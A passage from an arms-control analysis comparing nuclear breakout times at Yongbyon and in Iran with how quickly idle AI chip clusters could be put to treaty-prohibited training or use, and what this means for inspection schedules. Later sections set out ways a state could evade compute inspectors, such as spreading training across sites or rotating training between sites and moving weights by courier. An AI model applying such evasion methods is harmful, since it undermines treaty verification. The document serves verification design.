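Hecker's overall estimate therefore depended on fuel. Workers had removed only about a quarter of the old fuel from the reactor, and he thought North Korea could restart everything in 6 to 12 months. He expected 12 to 18 months if they removed the rest and North Korea also gave up its stored rods. Bending those rods out of shape would add several months to a restart, and selling them would add about a year. Either step might have delayed a restart longer than cutting the cooling pipes.

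Those figures cover only conversion time. Once running, the reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so it would need 16 months to make the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Adding Hecker's longer estimate for conversion brings the total to between 28 and 34 months. The used fuel would then still have to cool and go through the reprocessing plant.

North Korea also had a faster route. The fuel it was removing already contained 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, and extracting that plutonium required only the reprocessing plant. Analysts have to compare all the routes, because the fastest one determines the breakout time.

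Inspectors left Yongbyon on 16 April 2009, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea said that it had finished reprocessing the fuel by the end of August, which fits Hecker's estimate of months for the reprocessing plant. The reactor did not restart until August 2013, more than four years after the inspectors left. Satellite images described by 38 North (2013) showed that workers had not rebuilt the cooling tower but had connected the old reactor to a pump house built for a new one. The main obstacle was still the availability of fuel, as Hecker had identified. The long delay doesn't prove his range wrong, because outsiders do not know when North Korea began trying to restart the reactor.

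### The restart of 2003

Yongbyon's first restart was much faster. The reactor had run from 1986 to 1994, when North Korea agreed to freeze it under the Agreed Framework with the United States. The freeze also covered the reprocessing plant, the fuel plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern power reactors and supply fuel oil.

The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. They worked in pairs, in shifts of four to six weeks, according to the Mail & Guardian. They checked seals, replayed camera footage to look for manipulation, and inspected the pool that held about 8,000 used fuel rods. American and North Korean workers sealed the rods in 400 steel canisters, finishing in June 2000.

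In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium suspended the oil deliveries, and North Korea ended the freeze. The dates below come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, and Hecker's testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea* (2004).

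| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea tells the IAEA that it is lifting the freeze |
| 21–24 December | Its workers cut the seals and disable the cameras |
| 26 December | The IAEA says that workers are moving fresh fuel into the reactor |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave |
| Mid-January 2003 | Reprocessing begins, according to North Korea |
| February | The reactor restarts, according to North Korea |
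| End of June | Reprocessing ends, according to North Korea |

In late December North Korea told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months. Voice of America's *North Korean Yongbyon Reactor Could be Operational Within Weeks* (2003) reports that on 11 January a North Korean diplomat predicted it would take weeks, not months. The Congressional Research Service (2004) dates the restart to January, but officials at Yongbyon told Hecker it was February. The Arms Control Association reported that the US State Department condemned the restart on 27 February. A satellite image in the Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003) shows steam above the cooling tower.

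If the February date is right, the restart took between seven and eleven weeks from the letter of 12 December. North Korea could have prepared earlier where inspectors weren't looking, but the inspectors would probably have noticed work on the sealed equipment. The restart was quick because the plant was complete and a load of fuel was ready. Nobody had cut the pipes or removed the control rod drives, steps that workers took or planned to take in the later shutdown.

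### The plutonium that was already there

North Korea's fastest route to plutonium in 2003 was the used fuel in the pool. Officials told Hecker that they had reprocessed all 8,000 rods, about 50 tonnes of uranium, in one campaign lasting about five and a half months. At their claimed capacity of 375 kilograms a day, the job would have taken about 133 days of continuous work, so that duration is at least plausible. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for three significant quantities. The reactor would have needed four or five years to make that much.

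North Korea's dates are open to some doubt. The Institute for Science and International Security saw no obvious activity at the reprocessing plant in its March image. When Hecker visited in January 2004, he could confirm only that the pool was empty and the plant was in good repair. His hosts let him choose a closed canister and open it under water to check that the rods were gone. They also showed him what they said was plutonium metal from the campaign, but he had no instruments to identify it or determine its age.

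If North Korea's account is true, it had separated its first 8 kilograms of plutonium by about the beginning of March, seven weeks after it started. The IAEA had learned of the broken seals almost immediately. Its governing board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February, but the Council did not express "concern" until 9 April, when about half of the fuel would have gone through the plant. In the timeliness test, detection took almost no time, but the breakout would have been over before the Council expressed even mild concern.

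### What eight idle years had done

Some parts of Yongbyon aged much worse than others. The small reactor ran smoothly after the freeze, and officials told Hecker that it had reached full power. At the fuel plant, equipment for one middle stage had deteriorated so badly that North Korea abandoned the building. By 2007, the country had installed makeshift replacement equipment with limited capacity.

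The two unfinished reactors, at Yongbyon and Taechon, deteriorated most. Officials said that when work stopped in 1994, the 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon was within a year of completion and the larger one at Taechon was still under construction. By 2004 the 50-megawatt reactor's concrete had cracked, its steel exhaust tower was heavily corroded, and the building was still open to the weather. In 2006 the director of Yongbyon said that he still meant to finish it but that weaknesses in North Korean industry had delayed the work, according to Arms Control Wonk's *50 MWe Reactor* (2022). By 2008 Hecker thought neither reactor could be saved.

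Losing the two larger reactors mattered far more than the small reactor's eight idle years. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* estimates that the two would have made 56 and 220 kilograms of plutonium a year. North Korea came out of the freeze with only the small reactor, which made 6 kilograms a year. Inspectors who looked only at how soon the complex could restart would have missed the freeze's main achievement, keeping the complex's future output low.

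### What slows a restart and what speeds it

Corrosion does the most damage when nobody is allowed to repair it. During the shutdown that began in 2007, Yongbyon officials told Hecker that they could not maintain any of the sealed equipment and would eventually lose the ability to restart it. A ban on maintenance therefore lengthens conversion time every year while requiring little from the inspecting party. Such a ban can also be dangerous, because the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon still held about 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste that needed treatment before the equipment decayed.

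Removing parts delays a restart less if the owner keeps them. North Korea stored everything its workers took out in 2007 and 2008, so Hecker thought it could reverse every step. The 2013 restart also shows that engineers may find a way around a missing part. North Korea restarted without rebuilding the cooling tower, so analysts could not have relied on that construction as a warning.

Staff can be as hard to replace as machinery. About 1,000 scientists and technicians lived and worked at Yongbyon in 2004, so the complex had kept a large workforce through the first freeze. Its director told Hecker that year that all of them, including him, would have to find new jobs if North Korea gave up its nuclear work. Unplanned events can also delay a restart. The Carnegie Endowment thinks floods and the coronavirus pandemic probably postponed a later restart of the Yongbyon reactor until 2021.

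A shut plant can produce again sooner if its staff have run it before. North Korean officials said they tested their reprocessing plant in 1990 with 80 used fuel rods and extracted about 60 grams of plutonium. That was far too little for a weapon, but staff learned that the process worked, and after the freeze they did not have to find basic faults in an untested plant. Regular maintenance and a trained crew also shorten a restart, so Stepnogorsk was more dangerous with its 800 employees than it would have been empty. Inspectors estimating how long a restart would take should ask when the staff last ran the equipment and whether any of them still work there.

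### A year for 5,060 centrifuges

A running enrichment plant needs no restart, so analysts can estimate its breakout time with a short calculation:

breakout time in years = separative work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each).

Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, according to Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute, a think tank. The 2015 deal left 5,060 first-generation centrifuges running at Natanz. If each produced one unit a year, together they would need just under twelve months (5,000 ÷ 5,060 = 0.99 years).

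The answer depends heavily on each machine's output, which analysts disputed. The Washington Institute reports that the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 units a year, while Iran used a figure of 0.66. Heinonen's fact sheet gives a measured range of 0.75 to 1.

| Yearly output per centrifuge | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.9 months |
| 0.9 | 13.2 months |
| 0.75 | 15.8 months |
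| 0.66 | 18 months |

The American assumption was more cautious, because an inspecting party that underestimates the machines will think it has more time than it does. Production would take longer if machines broke and were not replaced. If a tenth of them failed at the start, twelve months would become a little over thirteen.

Using more centrifuges shortens the time in proportion. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 6.8 months for the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in October 2015, and 10 months for the 6,104 the deal let it keep installed, including those at Fordow.

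### Stored machines and enriched uranium

This calculation starts with natural uranium and assumes that Iran adds no centrifuges, although it had about 13,000 more in storage. Alan Kuperman, a critic of the deal, called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave its spare centrifuges unused if it cheated. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran would use them, but argues that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines would take considerable time.

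An invented schedule shows how much this matters. Suppose Iran had installed 1,000 stored machines a month, and each had immediately begun producing at a rate of one unit a year. After T months the plant would have done

5,060 × T/12 + 1,000 × T²/24 units of work.

If the plant installed 1,000 machines a month, it would reach 5,000 units after seven months, with about 12,000 machines running. At 500 a month, it would take about eight and a half months. Halving the installation rate adds only about six weeks because the machines already running at the start produce most of the output in both cases.

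Heinonen's estimates, in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*, are similar. He thought Iran could break out in seven to eight months, including installation time, if it increased its first-generation machines to 11,000 and added 1,000 of a newer model that does four or five times as much work. With about 19,000 first-generation machines, he thought it would need less than half a year.

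A stock of enriched uranium can save even more time, because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Raising its share to 3.5%, a level used in power stations, means removing about 800 of the other atoms. Going on to 90%, which is weapons grade, means removing fewer than 200 more. These figures are only a rough guide to the work involved, because real plants also lose some uranium-235 and the work is not exactly proportional to the atoms removed.

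This is why the deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) says that when negotiations began, Iran had 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, some enriched to nearly 20%, and its breakout time was only weeks. American negotiators had instructions to extend this to a year for at least a decade. The deal limited the stock to 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67%. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calculates that this limit and the cap on centrifuges together gave a breakout time of more than a year.

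### Why analysts disagreed about Iran

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that the Obama administration was not demanding inspections invasive enough to rule out a large undeclared stock of Iranian centrifuges. Defense One notes that Iran would need much longer than a year if it used only secret sites. Both points can be true, because hidden machines are most useful when run alongside declared ones. At one unit each, 2,000 hidden machines would need two and a half years on their own, but adding them to the declared plant would cut its time from twelve months to eight and a half.

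The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) examined Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment later in the deal, and estimated that breakout time would fall from one year to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. A year earlier, without having seen the plan, it had estimated six months.

Analysts were also measuring different things. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that people often discuss breakout without agreeing on its definition or the assumptions behind the calculation. The usual figure covers only the time needed to produce material for one bomb, and the Association stresses that it measures a state's capability, not its intent. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said that Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks, since the deal's limits had collapsed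 and Iran held uranium enriched to 60%. Before the attacks of June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to produce the material and build a bomb, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*. The two figures are compatible if most of those months would go to building the bomb.

### Estimates since the strikes

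After the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a complete bomb, longer than they had estimated before. The Straits Times reported that this estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but apparently did not destroy all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA says the stock from before the strikes would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and believes about half of it was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

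Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's atomic energy commission for over 40 years, gives a longer estimate in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*. He doubts that the damage will delay Iran by more than another two or three years, because Iran still has the staff, the knowledge and most or all of the equipment it needs. His estimate is for rebuilding the whole programme, which would take longer than making one bomb from uranium Iran already has.

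In November 2026 it was still unclear how much of the uranium enriched to 60% had survived, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*. Analysts can still do the division, but they have to guess both that amount and the number of machines. The American estimate of nine months to a year is best treated as an intelligence judgement, because the agencies have not published the assumptions behind it.

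## How quickly idle chips could be put to prohibited use

The breakout time of an AI cluster, like that of a nuclear plant, is the time needed to convert it plus the time the machines then need to finish the prohibited work. For chips, the second part can be calculated by dividing the computation required by the cluster's speed. Conversion time is harder to estimate, because no state appears to have closed a cluster under inspection, let alone restarted one. The best evidence comes from companies that have built or taken over clusters quickly.

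The estimates in this section are for 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed assumed earlier for an H100. They also assume that the host has trained staff and has already done all the preparation the treaty allows.

### The jobs between a decision and a running cluster

A cluster's chips may start in storage, installed without power, powered but unused, or busy with permitted work. Chips further along this sequence need fewer steps before they can be put to prohibited use.

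| Job | Which chips need it | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit out a building with power and cooling | Stored chips with no hall ready | 3 months to 2 years | Company claims |
| Install and connect the racks | Stored chips | 3 to 4 weeks | Company claim and outside estimate |
| Restore power and cooling | Installed, unpowered chips | 1 to 7 days | Guess |
| Replace the cables between racks | Installed, unpowered chips, if inspectors had the cables removed | 1 to 5 days | Guess |
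| Test and repair | All except working chips | Hours to 2 weeks | Guess |
| Load the software | All | Minutes to a day | Guess |
| Copy in the training data | Chips that will train a model | About 9 hours | Arithmetic |
| Copy in the model's weights | Chips that will run an existing model | Under 20 minutes | Arithmetic |

The figure for data assumes 10 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each, sent over a 10-gigabit connection. A host can prepare its software and data while electricians are still at work, so neither is likely to delay a restart by much.

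### How fast xAI filled its halls

Colossus, the Memphis data centre with the disputed turbines, is the best-known example of fast installation. NVIDIA (2024) announced that xAI and NVIDIA had built the 100,000-chip system in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe the cluster as built "from scratch", but xAI reused the shell of a factory, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a 2026 share prospectus. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.)

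The 19 days may not cover the whole cluster, because training can begin on the first racks while workers install the rest. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first 25,000 H100-equivalents to 11 August 2024 and the full 100,000 to 2 September. That is 75,000 chips in 22 days, or about 3,400 a day. At that pace, 100,000 would take 29 days, so the table gives three to four weeks.

If installing and starting the racks took 19 of the 122 days, the building, its electricity and its cooling took the other 103. A host that keeps chips in a warehouse and has an empty hall with power and cooling has therefore already done most of the slow work. Inspectors who count only chips would miss this, so a declaration of idle capacity should include empty halls.

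SpaceX says it later built even faster at its second Memphis site, bringing about 110,000 newer chips online in 91 days and another 110,000 in 64 days. It compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land.

Satellite images suggest longer times. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and matches the first 110,000 chips to an image from 19 October, 233 days later. It does not count the next 110,000 until April 2026. The times also differ for the original site, where xAI's *Our gigafactory* claims that the company doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, but Epoch AI's timeline has 168 days between the two sizes.

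Both sets of figures could be correct. SpaceX does not say what event starts its 91 days, and that event could come much later than land clearing. Satellites also photograph sites only occasionally, so a cluster may run for weeks before it appears in an image. According to Epoch AI's notes on construction speeds, some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power and others when its chips come online.

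An inspecting party should probably plan around the shorter times, for the same reason that American negotiators assumed a high output for Iran's centrifuges. Most builders are slower than xAI, though. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power.

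Chips in storage could be put to prohibited use in roughly three to eight weeks if a hall is ready. This estimate allows up to four weeks for moving the chips and fixing faults. Without a ready hall, the range is three months to two years.

### Restarting an unpowered hall

Installed but unpowered chips should take less time to put to prohibited use than stored chips, because nobody has to move or mount them. Our estimate of one to four weeks is a guess based on the separate jobs involved.

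How quickly the host could put idle chips to use depends on how inspectors had disabled them. Suppose inspectors had removed all the cables between the 1,389 racks described earlier, and two people need four hours to recable one rack. Fifty pairs of workers, working around the clock, would finish in less than five days. If inspectors had only locked the main switch, the host could cut the lock in minutes.

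Engineers would then refill the cooling pipes, check for leaks, and turn on the racks in groups. Some equipment would fail after a long shutdown, particularly pumps, batteries and power supplies, and the number of failures is the most uncertain part of the estimate. These failures may not matter much, because a cluster can work with many of its parts missing. If a tenth of the chips never restart, a job that would have taken 2.9 days takes 3.2. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, cannot run at 90% power without its fuel-loading machine or its cooling pumps. Inspectors should therefore estimate when enough chips could run to matter, which may be well before all the repairs are finished.

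If a cluster is powered but unused, its host needs to do little more than load software and data and run some tests before putting it to prohibited use. A fair guess is that this would take from a few hours to three days, with the longer time for a host that has never run a large job on those chips.

### A new user for Colossus 1

Operators of working clusters routinely stop one job and start another. A host that has the prohibited program ready could probably switch within minutes, or within a day if it needs to rearrange its chips and copy in data, though these times are guesses.

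A change of user at Colossus 1 in 2026 gives a rough upper limit on the time needed. On 6 May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use the site's entire capacity, over 220,000 chips, and would get access "within the month". Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started by 1 June, but bases this on the stated plan. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the capacity at the two Memphis sites as "ramping in May and June 2026".

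A very large working cluster therefore passed from one company to another in about four to eight weeks, if the handover went to plan. A government that already controlled the cluster should be much faster, since it would not have to bring in another company's software and security arrangements. But this handover may have been unusually easy. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk said his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, so some of the chips may have been little used.

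Some clusters also suit one kind of work better than another. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Colossus 1's mixture of chip types made it unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models, and that Anthropic is using it for inference. The cluster can't have been unsuitable from the start, because NVIDIA described the original version, whose chips were all of one generation, as training Grok. Adding newer chips plausibly made it harder to run one job across the whole site, because in ordinary training the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. A host switching such a cluster from inference to training might use only part of it.

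### Dividing the job by the speed

Once the chips are running, the remaining time is

computing time = operations in the job ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips together do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The table compares them with the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 had by June 2026.

| Size of job | 100,000 chips | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
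|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 4 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 37 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 6 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 13 days |

The figures for the larger cluster are too optimistic because they assume that chips work together equally well at any scale. They still show how quickly an assumption about what counts as a "large" cluster can become outdated. A site with 100,000 chips was the world's largest in September 2024, and the record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

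The limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP come from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would have to approve and monitor training runs between the two limits, and runs above the higher one would be illegal. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. On these assumptions, 100,000 chips could train either model in a day and a half.

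Adding conversion time to computing time gives the breakout time.

| Starting point | Conversion time | Breakout, 10²⁴ FLOP | Breakout, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage, with a hall ready | 3 to 8 weeks | 3 to 8 weeks | 5½ to 6½ months |
| Installed, unpowered | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks | 5 to 6 months |
| Powered, unused | Hours to 3 days | Less than 4 days | About 5 months |
| Permitted work | Minutes to a day | 7 to 31 hours | About 5 months |

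Whether idle chips are in storage or in working order matters far more under a low compute limit than under a high one. If the treaty forbids jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP, a host with stored chips needs weeks to break it, but a host with working chips can do so overnight, before most governments could agree on a response. If the treaty forbids only jobs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the computation takes about five months, and storing the chips beforehand adds at most eight weeks to that. Inspectors then have months to notice the job, if they can tell it apart from permitted work.

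Even a high limit offers less protection when the cluster is larger. At Colossus 2, the same job might take two weeks, so the condition of the chips would matter again.

A host might also accept a slow training run. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) put the typical run at about 100 days and assume that no developer would want to spend more than about 18 months on one. They count a regulation as effectively safe if it forces a violator to take three years or more, because other developers would have overtaken the violator's model by then. That is reasonable in a competitive market but less so under a treaty that stops everyone else's progress, because a model trained in secret over three years could still be the best in the world when it was finished.

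### Models that need no training

All these computing times are for training. If the prohibited act is running an existing model, the computing time is close to zero, so the breakout time is just the conversion time.

Copying the weights takes very little time. A file of one terabyte, enough for a very large model, crosses a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold it, so 100,000 chips could hold 6,250 copies. The host would have to send only one copy from outside. The first group of chips could pass the file to a second, and those two could pass it to two more. Thirteen rounds of doubling would reach every group. If each round took 80 seconds, the whole cluster would be loaded in less than twenty minutes.

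At the rate in the previous example, where 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 78 million tokens per second. If an AI agent breaking into computer networks used 100 tokens per second, the cluster could run about 780,000 such agents at once.

Stored weights count as latent capability because a host can put them to use quickly. Even if a treaty's limit on training would take a host five months to break, the host may need an hour or less to start running a dangerous model it trained before the treaty. No inspection procedure could detect this, reach a judgement and produce a response in time. The treaty would have to keep the chips off or keep the weights away from them.

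Keeping the weights away is difficult because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a phone, and copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a model whose developer has protected it since training began. For older models, inspectors would have to trust that nobody had made an extra copy. Iran's missing centrifuge records show how hard it is to prove such a claim afterwards, even for machines that have to be made in a factory.

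An unfinished model is also useful to a host, which can continue training from the last checkpoint. If the host had completed 90% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began, it could finish the rest on 100,000 chips in about two weeks, whereas the full run would take 145 days. A treaty that limits the size of a training run therefore has to count the computation already used to train the model, and inspectors would need to know the history of any checkpoint that a host proposes to train further.

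### Small clusters that work as one

The calculations so far treat each cluster separately. Working alone, an idle site with 5,000 chips would need 58 days for a job of 10²⁵ FLOP. If twenty such sites could work as one cluster, they would need three days, or less than four with the 30% penalty mentioned earlier.

Newer training methods exchange updates between sites far less often than the usual method, which does so after every step. Each site trains an identical copy of the model on its own share of the data for perhaps several hundred steps, then sends out only the overall change in its weights. A program combines the changes from all the sites into a new common model, and the sites begin again from there.

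A site with a 5-gigabit connection would need a little over five minutes to send the 200-gigabyte update from the earlier example. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange changes every 500 steps, they compute for 83 minutes between exchanges, so sending the update adds about 6% to the time. A small company could rent such a connection, which is about thirty times faster than the deliberately slow links that inspectors might impose.

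Published experiments have grown quickly in scale. Seferis and Fist cite early tests with models of 100 million to 1 billion weights, which used four servers of eight H100s each and needed about 500 times less communication than standard training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 72 billion weights that unvetted volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues say it performs competitively with models trained in the usual way with similar or more computing power.

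Google has tested a training method meant for its own data centres, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google used it to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model did as well on standard language tests as one trained in a single data centre, and the sites needed 236 times less bandwidth than with ordinary training. A failure at one site delayed only that site's contribution. Sites with different generations of chips could train together, each at its own speed, so a host could combine whatever idle equipment it had.

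These models are still small next to the largest ones. A common rule puts the training computation at six operations per weight for each token. For the volunteers' model, that gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is about half of MIRI's higher limit, a tenth of what gpt-oss-120B needed and a thousandth of 5 × 10²⁶. A hundred thousand chips in one building could do the same work in just over three hours. The method may work less well at a scale a thousand times greater, and the public results do not settle that.

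However, the volunteers had a much harder task than a state would. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on another internet training system, ordinary large-scale training relies on fast links, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one owner. People training a model over the internet lack all three, while a government with twenty data centres would lack only the fast links between sites, and could lay fibre to replace some of them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) similarly distinguishes large companies that split a run across their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet. The large companies are the better guide for arms control because their situation is closer to a state's.

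Such companies may not publish much evidence soon. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Their main motive for splitting a run is the difficulty of finding 10 gigawatts in one place, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A government hiding a violation would have a different motive and might split a much smaller run, even if that made training less efficient.

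The host could also avoid network links by using its clusters in turn. One site would train the model for about three days, save the weights on a drive and send them to the next site by courier. With twenty sites of 5,000 chips each, the job of 10²⁵ FLOP would still take about 58 days, but no site would be active for more than three days. If inspectors visited each site at random, on average once every ninety days, they would have only about an even chance of catching a site while it was training the model. Electricity meters at every site would be much more likely to detect the training.

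Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect both tricks. The companies already record how many chips each customer uses, how much data goes in and out, and how much energy the work takes. If they reported large jobs to a central body, it could look for jobs that fit together. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can run such training and that these companies report honestly, so their method would work better against a developer hiding from its own government than against a government that can give the cloud companies orders. Treaty inspectors could use the same idea only if they collected the records themselves. Either way, inspectors should add up a host's idle clusters before deciding whether the total is dangerous.

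### What two years under seal would add

Idle chips, unlike idle centrifuges, can become more productive while they are out of use, because researchers elsewhere may find ways to do the same training with fewer operations. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips that inspectors seal for two years will have 3² = 9 times its former effective power when it is unsealed. It will then be as useful as 900,000 chips would have been when it was sealed, and a model that would have taken it 145 days to train will take about 16 days.

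The factor of three is uncertain. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved about every sixteen months. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. The table applies these rates to the 145-day job.

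| Computing needed halves every | Gain per year | Gain in two years | New length of the 145-day job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 51 days |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 44 days |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 18 days |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 5 days |

A host might not get the whole gain. Some improvements depend on features that only newer chips have, such as low-precision arithmetic, and others help mainly with the largest models. The host's staff would also have to keep up with the research and practise it on other machines, much as the staff of a closed plant must stay in training. If the rest of the world keeps building, the sealed cluster also becomes relatively less important. At a doubling every seven months, the largest data centre grows elevenfold in two years.

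An agreement would probably slow the gain. Researchers find new methods by trying many ideas on real chips, and a treaty that limits training also limits their experiments. It would also reduce funding, since investors have less reason to pay for methods that nobody is allowed to use at scale. The MIRI draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. If such measures halved the pace, so that a threefold gain took two years instead of one, a cluster left idle for two years would come back with three times its former power instead of nine.

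The case has limits. Under the MIRI draft, training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Sixteen chips could complete a run of that size in 18 days, and many ideas can be tested first on models that small. A secret research group needs only a few people and produces no heat signature. Research also continues until the treaty takes effect, and the draft acknowledges that models trained at its higher limit may by then be much more capable than models of that size were when it was written. A treaty that sealed chips but left research alone would slow the gain less, though it may be easier to negotiate.

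Governments could compensate by lowering the limit over time, which the draft allows. At a factor of three a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to keep out the same models. But the 100,000 chips that needed seven hours to reach the old limit would reach the new one in 46 minutes, so each reduction would leave inspectors less time to catch a violation on chips that were already running.

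## Comparing plants with clusters and choosing how to inspect

A large AI cluster is about as conspicuous as a nuclear reactor, but its work is as hard to judge from outside as a fermentation plant's, and its parts are as easy to hide as centrifuges. In the table comparing these facilities, the times for chemical and biological plants are rough guesses because they depend on whether the owner already has the ingredients and a trained crew.

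| | Plutonium reactor | Centrifuge plant | Chemical plant | Biological plant | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility when built | High | Low; looks like a factory | High, but looks ordinary | Low; few distinctive features | High for large sites, low for small ones |
| Visibility when running | Heat and vapour | Very little | Activity, but not the product | Activity, but not the product | Heat and power use, but not the type of work |
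| Ease of hiding parts | Hard for the core vessel | Easy | Moderate | Easy | Easy for chips, very easy for weights |
| Conversion time | Weeks to years | None if running; months to add stored machines | Days to months | Days to weeks | Minutes to 8 weeks if a hall is ready |
| Time to a significant result | About 16 months at Yongbyon | Weeks to a year | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Minutes to run a model; hours to months to train one |
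| Traces afterwards | Radioactive products that last for years | Uranium particles in the building | Residues, sometimes for years | Few after a thorough cleaning | Almost none without a record |

Traces matter because they let inspectors discover a violation after it has happened. In 1992 IAEA chemists analysed samples from Yongbyon and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. An AI chip, by contrast, looks the same after a forbidden job as it did before. The host can delete the logs, copy the model onto a drive and take the drive away. Inspectors who arrive a week late may find nothing, so they need equipment that records the chips' activity as it happens.

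### How long inspectors can stay away

The timeliness test requires detection time plus response time to be shorter than breakout time. If inspectors rely on visits, the worst case is a host that starts to cheat just after they leave, so

longest gap between visits = breakout time − analysis time − response time.

Suppose a plant has a breakout time of 60 days. If inspectors need 5 days to analyse what they find and governments need 25 to respond, the gap between inspections can be up to 60 − 5 − 25 = 30 days.

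The 60 days should run from the first step that inspectors could recognise as a violation. If the host can lawfully do the first 20 days' work, only 40 days remain and the longest gap between visits falls to 10 days. Inspectors may also miss a violation. If each visit has an 80% chance of revealing it, visits every 30 days leave the host a 20% chance of finishing before anyone can stop it. Visits every 15 days give inspectors two opportunities to detect the violation in time, which reduces the host's chance to 4% if the results of the visits are independent.

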